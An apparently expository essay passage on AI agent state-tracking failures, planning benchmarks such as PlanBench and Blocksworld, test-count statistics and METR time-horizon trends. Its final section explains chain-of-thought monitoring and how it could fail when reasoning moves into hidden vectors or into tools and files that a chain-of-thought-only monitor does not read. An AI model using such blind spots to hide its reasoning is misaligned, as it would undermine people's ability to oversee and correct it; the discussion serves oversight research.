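Many failures that researchers call "state drift" don't involve a long chain of updates. *Omni-Workspace* (2026) divides the errors of office assistants into mistakes in single operations and failures to keep track of the task. The most common failure in the second group was leaving out a requirement. A requirement such as "save the report as a PDF" normally appears once and never changes, so recovering it takes one lookup. That puts it at the easiest level of StateBench.

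Other failures come from perception or judgement. The clean-slate bias is a problem of perception, since the agent fails to look. In *OSWorld 2.0*, some agents showed poor judgement by submitting an incomplete application when they should have asked the user for the missing financial documents. They needed a better idea of what to do about the missing documents, not a longer chain of reasoning to discover that they were missing.

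The lock experiment comes closest to a true serial failure, because the effect of each switch depends on the setting before it. For other tasks, a developer could look for the cause of errors by replacing some of the events that change the state with irrelevant ones of the same length. If the errors disappear, the chain of updates probably caused them, but if they remain, the length of the text or poor retrieval is a more likely cause.

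A remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested several ways of giving an agent the state of its task, from a checklist in the prompt to a program that blocked any action that violated the state. On simulated airline customer service, blocking raised the success rate of a 235-billion-parameter model from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the airline's rules even without blocking. In another test, where the agent had to recognise a cue to act, showing it a record of the task worked at least as well as blocking. When the blocking program got the cues wrong, the smaller model did worse than with a plain transcript.

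### Planning without tools

Classical planning problems test how well a model can foresee the results of its actions when it can't carry them out. Each problem gives the starting state, the goal and the exact effect of every action, and the model must write the whole plan as text. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of these problems that includes the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) recounts that models of the time consistently failed on puzzles with more than a few blocks, even when they wrote out their reasoning. These results became the main evidence that language models cannot plan.

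PlanBench is now nearly solved. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, whether or not it could use a formal planner. GPT-5.4 improved a lot with the planner, reaching 100% on three of the sets and above 90% on the fourth.

The PlanBench problems are also short, with at most 5 blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 new problems of eight kinds, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models could reason in writing but couldn't use tools, and a program checked every plan. A second version of the problems replaced all the meaningful names, such as "truck" and "drive", with random strings.

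| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In its reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random names, so it may have recalled similar examples from its training. But it solved only seven fewer problems than before on the four kinds it never recognised, so the claim that language models can't plan no longer holds.

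Some of the valid plans were hundreds of steps long, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps. These lengths don't necessarily contradict a limit of a few dozen swaps, because the length of a plan is a poor measure of how hard its state is to follow. GPT-5's longest plan was for a lift carrying passengers between floors. The lift can serve them one after another, so each part of the plan depends on little more than where the lift is and who is still waiting. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the stacks from scratch, which makes the plan longer but keeps the state simple. On Sokoban, where pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved only 15 of 45 problems. But Sokoban also requires much more search, and the best classical planner solved only 22.

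Gemini still failed on 115 of the 360 problems. Corrêa and colleagues could discard the invalid plans because they had a program that applied each action in turn and checked whether the rules allowed it. A user without one would have had to find the errors by hand. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) objects that text-only tests leave out execution and validation. An agent that can act can try the first few steps, look at the result and revise the rest.

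### What a user can reasonably trust

A plan that someone can run and check deserves more trust than one that a model has only written out. For the migration, good evidence would be a program that has already run on a copy, and a comparison of every address before and after. A confidently worded seven-step plan would be much weaker evidence, even if each step looked sensible. When nobody can check the whole plan in advance, the user can approve only the steps up to the next point where the agent can read the state.

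Where possible, the check should also be a test from outside the model, rather than asking the agent whether it has made a mistake. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere.

Agents should reread the state at intervals because their notes go out of date. This matters most before an action they can't undo and after anything else could have changed the data. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) builds this into the agent's routine. One part of the system does a round of work, an audit checks the result, and a manager updates a short record of the requirements, completed actions and known facts. The system then discards that round's working history, so old mistakes and outdated notes don't fill the prompt. However, any error the audit misses goes into the record, and later rounds will rely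 on it.

Tests should be as long as the longest task the agent will face. The small transformers that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained learned each length almost separately. Commercial agents are very different systems, but this result is a good reason not to assume that an agent can handle a hundred updates because it can handle ten. A long test should also include as many state changes as the real task, since extra text alone wouldn't test the same ability.

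The number of tests limits how much confidence they can justify. If an agent's true success rate is 99%, its chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

A perfect score on 300 tests is therefore good evidence of a success rate above 99%, while a perfect score on 20 supports only a rate above about 86%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. Hundreds of near-copies of one task wouldn't be enough, because they might all leave out the situation in which the agent fails.

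### Will scaling and tools make the limit irrelevant?

These precautions could soon become unnecessary. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon will grow to about 270 hours within a year. The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves were less certain. Agents can also hand any exact chain of steps to a program, so it may not matter how many swaps a model can follow unaided.

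However, a tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't represent the same progress at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

So far, agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, which suggests that scale and tools have not removed the obstacles. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

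The gap is much larger at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal results at 80% success with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks at the same success rate. For matching models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes. The benchmark figures were converted from a general capability score rather than measured directly by METR, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

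Unclear goals, missing context and poor judgement would also produce this shortfall, so it isn't evidence that serial depth is the obstacle. METR's newer tests give some support to these other explanations. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even in these tests, the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

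The reply is therefore right about the many tasks in which an agent can read the state, run code and check the result. The limit on a single forward pass already matters little in those tasks. It matters more at steps 5 to 7 of the migration, where the agent has to make predictions. Tools can turn some predictions into observations, for example by trying a change on a copy first, but the agent can't try a change on a copy of the customers or of a program it doesn't know about. Larger models may get better at such predictions, but success on tasks with readable state isn't evidence that they have.

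### Reasoning that people can read

The limit also helps with oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that if a task needs more serial steps than a model can perform internally, some of the reasoning has to pass through written text. A person or another program can then read that text and may notice a harmful plan before the agent acts on it.

How much this helps depends on whether the agent's written reasoning determines its action, as it did in the lock experiment. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave an agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent followed that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

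The advantage for oversight would shrink if models learned to do more steps in a single pass, or if looped and recurrent designs kept more of the reasoning in hidden vectors. Tools also move some of the reasoning out of the chain of thought and into programs and files. These are readable in principle, but a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss them.
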